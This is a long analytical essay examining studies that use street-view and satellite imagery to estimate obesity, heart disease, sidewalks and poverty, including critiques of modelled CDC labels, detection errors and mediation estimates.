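Two hypothetical tracts in the same county, Parkside and Roadside, each have 3,000 adults with the same mix of age, sex, race and education. Parkside has a large park and good sidewalks, while Roadside has a highway but no large park or good sidewalks. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses three groups of people instead of 208.

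| Group | Adults in each tract | Probability of obesity (%) | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 25 | 300 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 35 | 350 |
| 3 | 800 | 40 | 320 |
| All | 3,000 | 32.3 | 970 |

Parkside and Roadside both get an estimate of 32.3 percent. The park doesn't affect the estimate because the calculation has no input for parks.

The current method would also give Parkside and Roadside equal estimates, apart from small differences due to the way it assigns education. The CDC does not discuss such a case, but this follows from the inputs it lists for the 2025 release. They are the same personal characteristics, county poverty, and state and county effects, with nothing about parks, streets or buildings. The main change is that the population counts for small areas now come from the 2020 census instead of the 2010 one.

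Suppose that the park does reduce obesity, and that a door-to-door survey would find 28 percent obesity in Parkside and 36 percent in Roadside. An image model that had learned the effect of parks and predicted 28 and 36 would appear to be wrong by about 4 points in each tract, while a model that ignored the park and predicted 32.3 for both would get a perfect score.

Poverty enters the calculation only as a county average, so Roadside's estimate would still be 32.3 percent even if it were also much poorer than Parkside. Education captures some of the difference between rich and poor tracts, but the labels will understate the disease rate in poorer tracts where low income harms health in ways that education doesn't reflect.

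The CDC calls its figures the "statistically expected prevalence" and warns that they cannot reflect the effects of local programmes or policies. If a neighbourhood ran a very successful campaign against obesity, its estimate would stay too high. The CDC therefore advises communities to evaluate programmes with their own surveys. It also says that some confidence intervals are very broad, and that the estimates should not be used to rank the overall health of areas or to track local changes over time. People can use them to compare areas on a single disease if they account for the confidence intervals and the population mix.

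Some of this advice conflicts with how Chen and colleagues interpret their obesity maps. They suggest investigating clusters of neighbourhoods where the model is off by more than about 10 percent, because these may point to unusual local influences such as targeted interventions or dietary traditions. But a tract's label is itself calculated and doesn't reflect interventions there, so a gap between the image model's prediction and the label can only show that two calculations disagree.

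### What an image model can learn from these labels

Within a county, the poverty figure and the state and county effects are the same for every tract, so the labels differ only because the residents differ in age, sex, race and education. An image model that learns to predict these differences is therefore learning who lives where. It may recognise student housing or streets where many people have degrees. Because the labels depend partly on race, training also rewards the model for recognising streets where mostly Black or Hispanic people live, whether or not anything in those streets affects health.

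The labels contain more information about differences between counties than within them, because the county effects reflect residents' survey answers. If a county's parks make its residents healthier, its labels can be lower. But cities also differ in climate, cooking, state policy and many other things, and street images can reveal which city they come from. Most of the gain from images in the obesity study came from the city corrections, so that part of the gain has the most possible explanations.

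The size of the area studied can change the direction of an association. Bhagavathula and Williams (2026) used business listings instead of images to count shops, restaurants and gyms in 1,701 US counties, and compared the totals with diabetes estimates from PLACES. Counties with more of these businesses had slightly more diabetes, but at tract level the association reversed. Bhagavathula and Williams attribute this to confounding that depends on scale. The way the diabetes estimates are made may contribute, since a county's estimate draws on its own survey responses but the estimated differences between its tracts do not.

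Images improve on a model that already has demographic data, probably because they stand in for information that the CDC used to calculate the labels but the model lacks. Neither study tested this explanation. The CDC's calculation uses 13 age bands, eight racial or ethnic groups and four levels of education. The demographic data in the obesity study include only the median age, the shares of Black and Hispanic residents, and the share without a high school education. They have no separate variable for Asian residents and don't distinguish college graduates from people who stopped at high school.

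Median age shows how this could work. Suppose everyone in one tract is between 40 and 50, while the adults in another are a third students, a third people in their forties and a third retirees. Both tracts have a median age of about 45. If the survey model assigns the three age groups heart disease rates of 0.5, 3 and 14 percent, the first tract's label is 3 percent and the second's is nearly 6 percent. A comparison model given only the median age cannot distinguish the tracts, but a model given pictures of dormitories and retirement homes might. The images would then improve the prediction without containing any information about how the surroundings affect the heart.

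The obesity study also used data from different years. Its obesity labels came from the 2023 release of PLACES, which combines survey answers from 2021 with small-area population counts from 2010, while its demographic data came from a survey ending in 2019. In a tract that had gentrified since 2010, the label would still largely reflect the earlier residents, so an image model would be penalised for predictions based on the new cafés and renovated houses.

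Images still raised R² after the researchers included the deprivation indices, which restore some of the missing information. But the indices are summary scores, and a regression that simply adds up predictors cannot reproduce the CDC's calculation from them. A direct test would give the comparison model all 208 population groups, the education levels and the county. The CDC calculates the labels from exactly those inputs, so adding images to a sufficiently flexible model should improve its predictions very little. If images still helped a great deal, the inference would be wrong.

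The CDC tells researchers to be careful when they adjust for demographics in an analysis of PLACES estimates, because the estimates were themselves made using demographics. It refers them to Kong and Zhang's *The Use of Small Area Estimates in Place-Based Health Research* (2020), which warns that people who don't understand how such estimates are made may fit inappropriate models or misread the results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the obesity figures are modelled and that this could affect their precision. A bigger problem is that even precise labels could contain no information about a tract's parks.

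### Following patients instead

Researchers can avoid modelled labels by following real patients, as the same group did in *AI-Facilitated Assessment of Built Environment Using Neighborhood Satellite Imagery and Cardiovascular Risk* (2024). The study covered 64,230 people in northern Ohio who had had a scan for calcium deposits in the arteries of the heart, an early sign of disease. The researchers extracted features from satellite images of each patient's surroundings and built a single risk score from those that helped to predict heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and deaths.

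Patients in the top quarter of the score had a 56 percent higher observed risk than those in the bottom quarter. After adjustment for the calcium scan and the usual medical risk factors, the hazard ratio was 2.67. A hazard ratio is the factor by which the rate of events rises when the score goes up by a fixed amount. When the researchers also adjusted for the social vulnerability index, a standard census-based score of neighbourhood disadvantage, the hazard ratio fell to 1.54 (confidence interval 0.91 to 2.60) and was no longer statistically significant.

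On the logarithmic scale these models use, more than half of the association disappeared. The remaining estimate is too uncertain to show whether any association persists, since its interval includes both no association and a large one. The result is still the clearest evidence in this group's work of what image scores contain, because it uses real patients and labels that are not circular. Much of what the satellite images appeared to show about heart disease was information about disadvantage already available from the census.

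A study of a second cohort used street images, and its software measured how much of the view around each home consisted of trees, grass, sky, sidewalks, buildings and roads. The American College of Cardiology's *Mapping Heart Health* (2024) describes the results, which Chen presented at the college's annual meeting, and a 2025 article in the *European Journal of Preventive Cardiology* appears to cover the same cohort. The 49,887 participants (Healio, 2024) had also had calcium scans, mostly in northeastern Ohio, so many of them may have been in the satellite study too.

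About 2,000 participants had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease over a median of 27 months. People in areas with more sidewalks were 9 percent less likely to have such an event, and people in areas with the most "vertical greenspace", meaning trees and clear sky, were 5 percent less likely. Roughly 4 percent of all participants had an event, so a 9 percent lower risk is a difference of less than half a percentage point. Unlike the satellite result, these associations remained after the researchers adjusted for social vulnerability. The researchers also adjusted for age, race, sex, median household income, air pollution, noise and medical risk factors.

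This is better evidence than the tract studies offer, but it has weaknesses. Neither grass nor trees alone were associated with heart events. Only the combination of trees and sky was, and when researchers test several measures and combinations, one can easily show an association by chance. People who come for a heart scan are also not a random sample of residents.

Confounding is also possible despite the adjustments. The study adjusted for an area's social vulnerability and median income, but the listed adjustments do not include a person's own income or education. If wealthier people within an area choose streets with sidewalks, their wealth may explain their better heart health. The study had no data on how much people walked, so it could not test whether sidewalks improve health by encouraging walking, the most plausible mechanism. Chen stressed that the findings do not necessarily mean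 that planting trees or building sidewalks would reduce heart disease.

Much larger studies of patients show how unstable such associations are. *Google Street View-Derived Neighborhood Characteristics in California Associated with Coronary Heart Disease* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used the health records of 214,163 patients. *The built environment and adverse cardiovascular events in US veterans* (Moorthy, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed 770,990 veterans with existing cardiovascular disease for a median of four years. The table shows which features were associated with more or less heart disease in California, and with more or fewer cardiovascular events in the other two groups.

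| Feature in street images | Ohio scan patients | California patients | US veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenery | Fewer, if trees and sky are combined | Less | More, in deprived areas |
| Sidewalks | Fewer | – | More |
| Visible wires | – | More | Fewer |
| Old or dilapidated buildings | – | More | Fewer |

The veterans were 98 percent male and already ill, so their results may not apply to other groups. The associations were also small, with hazard ratios between 0.97 and 1.09. Since dilapidated buildings are unlikely to protect the heart, the features probably stand in partly for something else, such as whether people live in a city or in the country. The HMP Global Learning Network reports that crosswalks were associated with lower risk among rural veterans and higher risk among urban ones.

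*Using Convolutional Neural Networks to Derive Neighborhood Built Environments*, which analysed 164 million street images, found less obesity, high blood pressure and high cholesterol in tracts with more crosswalks and sidewalks. These associations run in the opposite direction from those in the veterans study, so a planner who read only one of the two papers would reach a different conclusion about whether crosswalks are good for the heart depending on which one it was. Using real patients solves the problem with the labels, but the direction of an association can still change with the population studied and the adjustments made.

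### What the heat maps explain

Chen and colleagues used heat maps to find out what their model responds to, because its features have no names to explain what they represent. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, which works on one feature at a time. The network's last image layers divide a picture into a coarse grid and record how strongly various visual patterns are present in each cell. Grad-CAM calculates how much each pattern influences the chosen feature, adds up the patterns in each cell using those influences as weights, and overlays the result on the photograph in colour. The bright areas affected the feature most.

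In the obesity study, one important feature highlighted trees and was associated with lower obesity, while others highlighted fences, utility poles and grass and were associated with higher obesity. In the heart disease study, the features associated with more disease seemed to highlight deteriorated buildings and cracked roads, while those associated with less disease highlighted street trees and well-built houses.

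The maps help rule out absurd explanations. Bright areas on the camera car's bonnet or Google's watermark would have shown the researchers that something was wrong. The maps also give a health department some idea of what the model responds to, which it couldn't get from a list of 4,096 numbers.

The maps are weaker as an explanation of how the model reaches its predictions. Someone has to decide what a few coloured pictures have in common, and a feature that activates on utility poles may be responding to narrow streets or a lack of tall buildings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation was a qualitative visual assessment and still needs checking by several raters. Sadeer Al-Kindi, who co-led the heart disease study, called the maps "semi-qualitative" and said the findings needed further investigation.

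The maps also come from different models than the headline results. In the obesity study, the researchers used XGBoost, a separate prediction method, to choose the important features, but the R² of 0.745 comes from a regression on combinations of many features. In the heart disease study, one method selected the features for the maps and another produced the 63 percent. A feature that matters a great deal in one model can hardly matter in the other, particularly when income and race are among the predictors.

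Even a perfect heat map would show only where in the image the information is, not why trees go with less obesity. Within a county, PLACES labels differ only because residents' characteristics differ, so those characteristics must explain the association. The heat map highlights trees because the people who live near them tend to belong to groups with less obesity in the national survey. It may highlight fences and utility poles because the people near them tend to belong to groups with more obesity. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that fences and poles may indicate suburban sprawl, where people walk less, and that their findings support policies for walkable, green streets. Those policies may well be good, but the labels could not have shown a benefit from them in any particular tract.

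Chen and colleagues also propose that doctors use the resulting risk maps when advising patients about exercise and other habits. This would repeat the ecological fallacy by applying an area's estimate to an individual. A doctor can instead weigh the patient and ask how much they walk.

Evidence that trees or sidewalks improve health would have to come from places where these features changed. Comparing a neighbourhood's disease rate before and after the change would not be enough, even if cases were counted properly. Khera points out that most large changes to the built environment happen during gentrification, which displaces people at high risk instead of making them healthier. The neighbourhood's disease rate would then fall even though its former residents were as ill as before. Researchers would need to follow the original residents, including those who moved away.

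## Google Street View as a measuring instrument: missing images, old images and misread sidewalks

Most of the American studies in the previous section used pictures from Google Street View, a service designed for navigation. Google decides which streets its cars photograph and how often they return, and software then identifies what the pictures contain. If either step works less well in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones, the data will contain more errors for poor neighbourhoods even before researchers use them to model health.

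### Which streets have recent pictures

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Street View for Whom?*, looked up the age of Google's latest picture at points on a grid across Seattle, Chicago, Detroit and Atlanta. They averaged the ages within each of 3,726 census block groups and compared them with census data. In Seattle and Chicago, richer areas had older pictures. In Seattle, image age had a correlation of 0.344 with median home value and 0.276 with median income. Denser areas and areas with more non-white residents had newer pictures. In Detroit, image age had almost no relationship with income or home value, and denser areas had slightly older pictures.

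The share of residents who walk to work was the most consistent predictor, with higher shares going with newer pictures in all four cities. This suggests that Google's cars return more often to busy central districts than to suburbs of detached houses. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (2025) cites an earlier evaluation that also concluded that Google's update schedule depends on population density and the weather. When Wang and colleagues put all their predictors into one regression, income was no longer significant, but the others, including home value, still were. Chicago supplied 57 percent of the block groups, so the regression reflects Chicago more than the other three cities.

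Wang and colleagues call this pattern "digital redlining", an odd term given that the richer areas have the older images. The correlation of 0.344 is also modest. Home value explains about 12 percent of the variation in image age in Seattle (0.344 squared), and we can't tell from the correlation whether the difference in age is closer to three months or three years.

They contrast their work with *Using google street view for systematic observation of the built environment* (Curtis, Curtis and colleagues, 2013), which they mistakenly credit with finding that poor neighbourhoods wait years longer for new pictures. Curtis and colleagues did not compare neighbourhoods by income. They clicked along 282 km of streets in five American places that had suffered a hurricane, tornado or wildfire, and marked every spot where the date on the pictures changed.

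The image date changed 353 times, and 82 percent of the changes were within 25 metres of an intersection. About 37 percent of the stretches with a single date were no longer than 100 metres. The frequency of changes varied widely by place, with 130 along 51 km of road in Tuscaloosa but only 35 along 99 km in Joplin. Changes near intersections are a problem for pedestrian research because most crosswalks are there. Someone inspecting a corner in Street View can see one side as it was before a repair and the other as it was afterwards.

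In Latin America, Street View images are older in poorer areas. Fry, Mooney and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Google Street View Image Availability in Latin American Cities*, placed points 500 metres apart across 371 cities in 11 countries and kept the 530,308 that had a road nearby. Google had an image within 100 metres of 45 percent of them. Coverage ranged from 8 percent in Central America to 52 percent in Mexico.

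Better-off areas had more pictures and newer ones. When the share of households above the poverty line was one standard deviation higher, the odds of having a picture were 1.39 times as high, which would raise coverage from 45 percent to about 53 percent. The pictures were also 4.6 months newer on average, but their dates varied more. Population density had no significant association with image age, unlike in three of the four American cities, where denser areas had newer pictures.

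The real gap in coverage may be wider than Fry and colleagues found, because the areas they compared averaged 890 square kilometres, far too large to separate a shanty town from the rich district beside it. They also had to drop points without a mapped road, and informal settlements often have none.

Missing images can distort estimates more than old ones. Suppose a district has 100 street points and Google has photographed 60 of them, 45 of which have sidewalks. The other 40 are in an informal settlement with no sidewalks. A model would estimate the district's sidewalk coverage at 75 percent when the true figure is 45 percent, and more images of the streets already photographed would not correct the error.

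### How much old pictures matter

An old picture misleads only if the street has changed since. Mooney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Built Environment Change over Time Using Google Street View Assessments*, examined how much streets had changed in New York, Chicago, Miami and San Diego. Trained auditors looked at the oldest and newest good pictures of 2,118 locations, taken a median of 10.5 years apart, and recorded whether each of 20 features was present. For 17 of the features, the old and new pictures matched at more than 90 percent of locations.

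Sidewalks, street lighting and vacant lots were especially stable, according to *From sidewalks to graffiti*, an account from Fred Hutch, the cancer centre where one of the researchers works. Litter changed most, in about a quarter of locations, but the share of locations with litter stayed nearly the same in each city. An old image could therefore misrepresent litter on a given street even if the citywide figure was still right. The only clear trend was an increase in bicycle infrastructure in all four cities.

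The features changed at a similar pace in rich and poor tracts, although signs of disinvestment, such as buildings in disrepair, were more common in poorer ones. This is reassuring about Seattle and Chicago because, even if the pictures of richer areas are a few years older, a sidewalk that was there in 2019 is probably still there.

However, a 90 percent match means less for rare features. If 4 percent of locations had a vacant lot in the old pictures and a different 4 percent had one in the new pictures, 92 percent of locations would still match, even though every original lot had been filled. The auditors also began with nearly 5,000 locations but could use only those with good pictures from both periods, so places that Google's cars seldom visit are probably under-represented.

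Mooney and colleagues limit their conclusion to neighbourhoods that researchers did not select for rapid change. The date of the image matters a lot when researchers select rapidly changing neighbourhoods to study gentrification or storm recovery, or when a city selects them to check whether last year's investment improved the streets.

Small measured changes are also hard to interpret. *Changes in the Neighborhood Built Environment and Chronic Health Conditions* used software to analyse 434,115 Street View images of Washington, DC. It reports that single-lane roads rose from 37 to 42 percent between 2014 and 2019, and interprets this as a sign of more compact development. That may be right, but a change of only five percentage points could also come from differences in camera position or picture quality. Having people check a sample of the same locations in both years would show whether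 the roads had changed.

### Finding sidewalks in two million pictures

In *Utilizing big data without domain knowledge impacts public health decision-making*, Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared what software detects in Street View with a city's records. They collected 2.02 million images of New York, facing four directions at points every 20 metres along the streets. Google's Vision API, a commercial service that labels pictures, gave each image a score for "sidewalk" and "zebra crossing". The researchers counted a feature as present if its score was above 0.8. A tract's sidewalk score was the share of its sampling points with a sidewalk.

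New York also publishes a map of its sidewalks, which Zhang and colleagues used to calculate the share of total area covered by sidewalk in each of 1,970 tracts. The correlation between this share and the Street View score was 0.214, which means that one measure accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation was higher within the Bronx (0.361), Manhattan (0.386), Queens (0.327) and Staten Island (0.331), but it was not significant in Brooklyn.

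The detector sometimes mistakes the side lanes of highways, bridges and parking lots for sidewalks because they have a similar shape. It also misses real sidewalks hidden by parked vehicles, construction work or the shade of trees.

It is unknown how often the software makes these mistakes. According to a preprint of the study, *Impact on Public Health Decision Making by Utilizing Big Data* (2024), the researchers found the errors by inspecting the 5 percent of tracts where the two measures disagreed most. The errors are therefore typical of the worst tracts, and a health department can't use them to estimate what share of the city's sidewalks the software missed. The paper's four examples of false sidewalks have scores between 0.71 and 0.74, which are below the study's own cut-off of 0.8, so none of these pictures would have counted as showing a sidewalk.

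The low correlation is also weaker evidence against the detector than it looks, because the detector's score is the share of sampling points with a sidewalk, while the city's figure is the share of land that sidewalks cover. In a hypothetical example, two tracts have a sidewalk on every street. The first has short blocks and wide sidewalks, which cover 12 percent of its land. The second is half cemetery and has narrow sidewalks, which cover 3 percent. A perfect detector would score both tracts at 100 percent, although the city's figure for the first is four times that for the second. If most New York streets have sidewalks, accurate detector scores should differ little between tracts, even though the land figures differ a lot.

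A researcher could test the detector more fairly by checking, at each sampling point, whether the same map shows a sidewalk within a few metres and whether the software reported one. These checks would give the detector's sensitivity and precision directly, both overall and separately for rich and poor tracts.

Zhang has another explanation for a related result, that tracts with more detected sidewalks did not have less obesity or diabetes. In *Can Google Street View Data Improve Public Health?*, reprinted by the Association of American Universities, Zhang suggests that many of New York's sidewalks are along highways, on bridges or in tunnels, where few people walk. But the paper lists highways and bridges as places where the software reports sidewalks that do not exist. If the sidewalks are real, they are a poor guide to how much people walk, and a city would need a better measure. If they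 are detection errors, it would need a better detector.

### Crosswalks, exercise and obesity

Zhang and colleagues then asked what a city should do about obesity and diabetes. Tracts with more detected crosswalks had less of both, after adjustment for socioeconomic status, age, sex and ethnicity. The obvious explanation would be that people walk more where crossing the street is easy, which would make exercise a mediator, a step between cause and effect.

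Mediation analysis splits an association into a part that goes through the mediator and a part that does not. Zhang and colleagues used physical inactivity, the share of adults who get no exercise in their leisure time, as the mediator. Two regressions give the pieces. The first estimates how inactivity changes with crosswalks, a coefficient called a. The second estimates how obesity changes with inactivity when crosswalks stay the same, called b. The mediated effect is a × b, and the rest is the direct effect:

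total effect = direct effect + a × b

For crosswalks and obesity, a is −0.682 and b is 3.60, so the mediated effect is their product, −2.46. The total effect is −1.11, so the direct effect is −1.11 + 2.46, or +1.35. The last column of the table shows the direct effects for the other three pairs, calculated the same way.

| Feature and disease | a | b | Mediated effect | Total effect | Implied direct effect |
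|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalks, obesity | −0.682 | 3.60 | −2.46 | −1.11 | +1.35 |
| Crosswalks, diabetes | −0.682 | 2.88 | −1.96 | −0.15 | +1.81 |
| Sidewalks, obesity | −0.253 | 3.93 | −1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Sidewalks, diabetes | −0.253 | 2.85 | −0.72 | +0.02 | +0.75 |

Every direct effect is positive. Taken literally, the estimates mean that crosswalks reduce obesity by getting people to exercise, but that between two tracts where people exercise equally, the one with more crosswalks has more obesity. It is hard to see how crosswalks themselves could increase obesity.

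The positive sign more likely comes from something the model leaves out. Crosswalks are more common on dense, busy streets, which may also have more fast food. The model assumes that inactivity leads to obesity, but obesity also makes exercise harder, which would make b too large. The CDC calculates the tract rates for obesity, diabetes and inactivity from the same population characteristics, so b partly measures how similar the CDC's formulas are.

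It is misleading to say that inactivity accounts for most of the crosswalk effect, because the mediated effect is 2.2 times the total effect for obesity and nearly 13 times for diabetes. When two large numbers of opposite sign almost cancel, a modest error in either one can change the total a great deal.

### What a city could do with the result

The study's best-known figure comes from a comparison of two hypothetical programmes. Zhang and colleagues sorted the tracts into thirds by crosswalk score. They then raised the scores of a tenth of the tracts in the lower two thirds to the average of the top third, and used the model to calculate the change in obesity and diabetes. They did the same with inactivity. The inactivity programme lowered obesity 4.17 times as much as the crosswalk programme (confidence interval 3.84 to 4.55) and diabetes 17.2 times as much (14.4 to 21.3).

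Dividing b by the total effect of crosswalks, using the values in the table, gives 3.2 for obesity and 18.8 for diabetes, fairly close to the published ratios. The diabetes ratio is so large because the total effect of crosswalks on diabetes is near zero. It does not show that exercise matters more for diabetes, since b is smaller for diabetes than for obesity.

The ratios also depend on the suspicious direct effects. If crosswalks have no harmful direct effect, their true effect on obesity is the mediated one, −2.46, and the same rough division gives 3.60/2.46, or about 1.5. For diabetes it gives 2.88/1.96, also about 1.5. The inactivity programme's advantage would then be much smaller than the ratios of 4.17 and 17.2 suggest.

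Errors in detecting crosswalks could inflate the ratios further, because random errors in measuring a cause make it look less effective than it is. Zhang and colleagues had a city map to check sidewalks against, but they did not check the crosswalk detections, which both ratios depend on. A label called "zebra crossing" may well miss crosswalks marked with two plain lines. Zhang and colleagues advise caution about the size of the Street View effects for this sort of reason, and report that the mediation result for sidewalks was also significant with the city's own data.

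The city couldn't use even an exact ratio to choose a programme, because it can't directly set a tract's level of inactivity. It can only try to lower it, for example by opening a gym, running walking groups or painting crosswalks. Zhang and colleagues' own model includes crosswalks among the causes of exercise, so their comparison is between an action the city can take and an outcome that action may change.

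There is better evidence that surroundings affect how much people walk. Stanford Report (2025) describes a study of more than 7,400 relocations across 1,600 American cities. People who moved to New York from less walkable cities increased their average from 5,600 to 7,000 steps a day. People who move may also change jobs or give up a car, and New York differs from other cities in many ways besides its crosswalks. Still, the same people walked more after they moved, which a comparison of tracts at one moment can't show.

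Rumi Chunara, the senior author of the New York study, told Adepoju, writing for *Harvard Public Health*, that raising activity levels could do far more for health than adding infrastructure. That is a reasonable warning against building sidewalks along highways and expecting people to lose weight, but as budget advice it leaves out cost. For example, if a programme that brought a tenth of the tracts up to the most active third cost $10 million and the matching crosswalks cost $1 million, the crosswalks would lower obesity 2.4 times as much per dollar, even if the programme's total effect were the full 4.17 times as large.

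A city could use the study by measuring exercise as the outcome. It could add crosswalks in some randomly chosen neighbourhoods and start walking groups in others, then measure how many more people walk in each and how much each intervention costs. It would not need Street View to locate the new crosswalks, since it would already know where they were.

### Equal and unequal errors

Detection errors distort comparisons between rich and poor areas in different ways, depending on whether the errors are the same in both. Take Hillview and Millside again, the well-off and poor neighbourhoods from the first section, and sample 100 street points in each. Hillview has sidewalks at 80 points and Millside at 50. Suppose the detector finds 80 percent of real sidewalks and also reports one at 10 percent of the points that have none. The number it reports is

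detected points = sensitivity × points with a sidewalk + false-alarm rate × points without one

which gives 64 + 2 = 66 for Hillview and 40 + 5 = 45 for Millside. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21.

If the detector has the same error rates in both areas, the apparent gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, here 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. As long as the detector is better than guessing, the order stays right, but the poor area's disadvantage looks smaller than it is. If the error rates differ between the areas, the apparent gap can be too small, too large or reversed.

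| Detector's errors | Hillview | Millside | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| The same in both places | 66 | 45 | 21 |
| Parked cars hide half of Millside's sidewalks | 66 | 30 | 36 |
| Trees hide 40 percent of Hillview's sidewalks, and highway lanes raise Millside's false-alarm rate to 30 percent | 50 | 55 | −5 |

In the last row, the poor neighbourhood appears to have better sidewalks than the rich one, so a city that ranked areas by detected sidewalks would send its builders to Hillview, the rich neighbourhood. The row combines two errors that Zhang and colleagues saw in New York. It seems plausible that rich areas have more street trees and that poor ones are more often beside a highway, but it would take data to show whether the errors follow that pattern.

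Unequal errors can also create false associations with health. If trees hide sidewalks mainly in rich areas, and rich areas have less obesity, then tracts with fewer detected sidewalks will tend to have less obesity even if sidewalks have no effect on weight. Adjusting for income removes only part of this association, because streets with the same average income can have different trees. Errors that are equally common in all areas usually hide real associations, which is another possible reason why detected sidewalks in New York were not associated with obesity.

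### Correcting the errors

Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, corrected for detection errors when they counted police cars in New York. Their pictures came from the dashboard cameras of rideshare drivers, and they used the counts to compare police presence between neighbourhoods. Their formula for the true share of pictures containing a police car is

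true share = detected share × precision + undetected share × miss share

where the miss share is the proportion of pictures without a detection that do contain a police car. The formula is correct if precision and the miss share are the same everywhere. Franchi and colleagues say that it fails otherwise, and so they checked.

They had people label 20,000 randomly chosen pictures and found no significant differences between neighbourhoods above and below the median on income, density and the shares of several racial groups. This is a good check, and most studies in this field have nothing like it. However, only 239 of the pictures contained a police car. If half of those came from each income group and precision was around 80 percent, a gap of up to about ten percentage points between the two groups could have gone undetected.

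The check is necessary because precision depends on how common the feature is as well as on how good the detector is. In the second row of the table above, the detector works equally well in both neighbourhoods, but 97 percent of its detections are right in Hillview (64 of 66), compared with 89 percent in Millside (40 of 45), because Hillview has more sidewalks.

Suppose a researcher pools the two neighbourhoods and corrects both counts using the average precision of 94 percent and the average miss share of 29 percent. The corrected figures are 72 for Hillview and 58 for Millside, a gap of 14. The true gap is 30 and the uncorrected gap was 21, so the correction makes the comparison less accurate. Franchi and colleagues found a mild form of this problem near police stations, where police cars are more common and the miss share was higher. Adjusting for it hardly changed their main results.

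When sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are equal in both places, one can instead solve the earlier equation for the truth:

true share = (detected share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For Hillview this gives (0.66 − 0.10)/0.70, or 80 percent, and for Millside (0.45 − 0.10)/0.70, or 50 percent, both of which are correct. If the two rates differ between rich and poor areas, the researcher needs to estimate them separately by having people check pictures from both.

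### Whether detectors do worse in poor areas

Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *ICON²*, directly measured how an object detector's errors varied with neighbourhood income. They trained a common type of detector on pictures taken from cars and divided the New York pictures into three equal groups by the median income of the neighbourhood shown. They measured accuracy by average precision, a score out of 100 that combines precision and sensitivity.

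| Object | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 48.7 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Truck | 44.8 | 45.7 | 48.5 |
| Pedestrian | 38.6 | 37.3 | 29.7 |
| Traffic sign | 38.0 | 37.8 | 35.2 |
| Average of all eight types | 38.4 | 37.3 | 35.4 |

In poor neighbourhoods, the detector was worse at finding cars but better at finding pedestrians, and its average performance across all object types was slightly better. So a detector is not necessarily less accurate in poor neighbourhoods, and researchers cannot estimate its error for sidewalks from its error for cars.

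Much of the difference in accuracy for cars has to do with how large they appear in the pictures. Cars took up less of the frame in poor neighbourhoods, and small objects are harder to detect. When Sudhakar and colleagues compared only cars of similar size, the spread in accuracy between income groups fell by half. For pedestrians, the best explanation they found was how often something blocked the view, which accounted for less than a tenth of the spread. They also noticed that more of the pictures from poor areas had been taken at night. Collecting more daytime pictures there would fix this imbalance, but adding more pictures of the same kind would not.

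Detectors are more clearly biased against the poor when the pictures show household objects. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world, and found that they recognised objects better in richer households. The same was true among 2,221 pictures from India alone, so differences between countries cannot fully explain the gap. *STAMP* (2026) reports that better models are more accurate for all income groups on a set of Dollar Street pictures, but that the gains are larger for richer households.

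Training methods can reduce unequal errors between cities. *Bridging Geographic Bias in Urban Streetscape Inference via Lifelong Learning* (2026) scored the look of streets and sorted cities into ten groups by economic output. With a standard ResNet-50, the average error varied by 0.080 between the groups and was concentrated in the poorest ones. With the paper's method, it varied by 0.029. This comparison does not cover differences between rich and poor districts within a city.

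None of these studies reports how often software misses or invents sidewalks and crosswalks in poor neighbourhoods compared with rich ones, which is the figure a health department using Street View would most need. Measuring this would not be expensive. If people checked 400 points with sidewalks in each income group, and the software found about 80 percent of them, they would know its sensitivity for each group to within about 4 percentage points. They would need a similar number of points without sidewalks to measure false alarms.

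## Satellite poverty maps and the allocation of aid

Satellites photograph all of the poorer world, including the large parts that Google's camera cars have skipped. Their images are therefore attractive for mapping poverty in countries that rarely hold surveys, and some governments already use such maps. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, list social assistance programmes in Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi that used them to choose which areas to help. When they tested the method in ten countries, the maps separated cities from countryside well but were usually worse at finding the poorest places within either.

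### One method in ten countries

Aiken and colleagues used Demographic and Health Surveys for seven of the countries (Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines). These surveys cover households in small clusters, each roughly a village or a city neighbourhood, and the label was an index of household assets averaged over each cluster. For Mexico, they built a similar index for each municipality from twelve items, such as refrigerators and internet access. For the United States, they used average household income in 2,331 areas of roughly 140,000 people each. India's label was consumption per person, which is a modelled estimate, like the CDC's disease rates.

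The image features came from MOSAIKS, a system that uses an untrained neural network. The network's weights are random, so each of its 4,000 features measures how strongly an image matches an arbitrary small pattern. A few of those patterns will happen to correlate with roofs, roads or fields, and a regression can identify which ones correlate with wealth. Aiken and colleagues averaged the features over up to 100 square-kilometre tiles covering each place.

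As in the obesity study, there were too many features for ordinary regression, since several countries had little more than 1,000 places. The researchers used ridge regression, which chooses the weights b that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × (b₁² + b₂² + …)

The second term penalises large weights, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger. The model was trained on a random 75 percent of each country's places and tested on the rest, and this was repeated 100 times with different splits.

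Aiken and colleagues defend the random splits by arguing that governments mostly use these maps to fill gaps between surveyed places. The results are weaker evidence about regions without surveys. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, trained a model on satellite and mobile phone data from eight of Sri Lanka's provinces and tested it on the ninth. The model identified 94 percent of the poorest quarter of areas when tested on the prosperous Western Province, but only 46 percent when tested on the Northern Province, which had suffered from armed conflict.

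### Town and countryside

The rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places alone, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places alone. Wealth was harder to predict in urban places than in rural ones in seven countries, while the reverse was true in Colombia, Peru and the United States.

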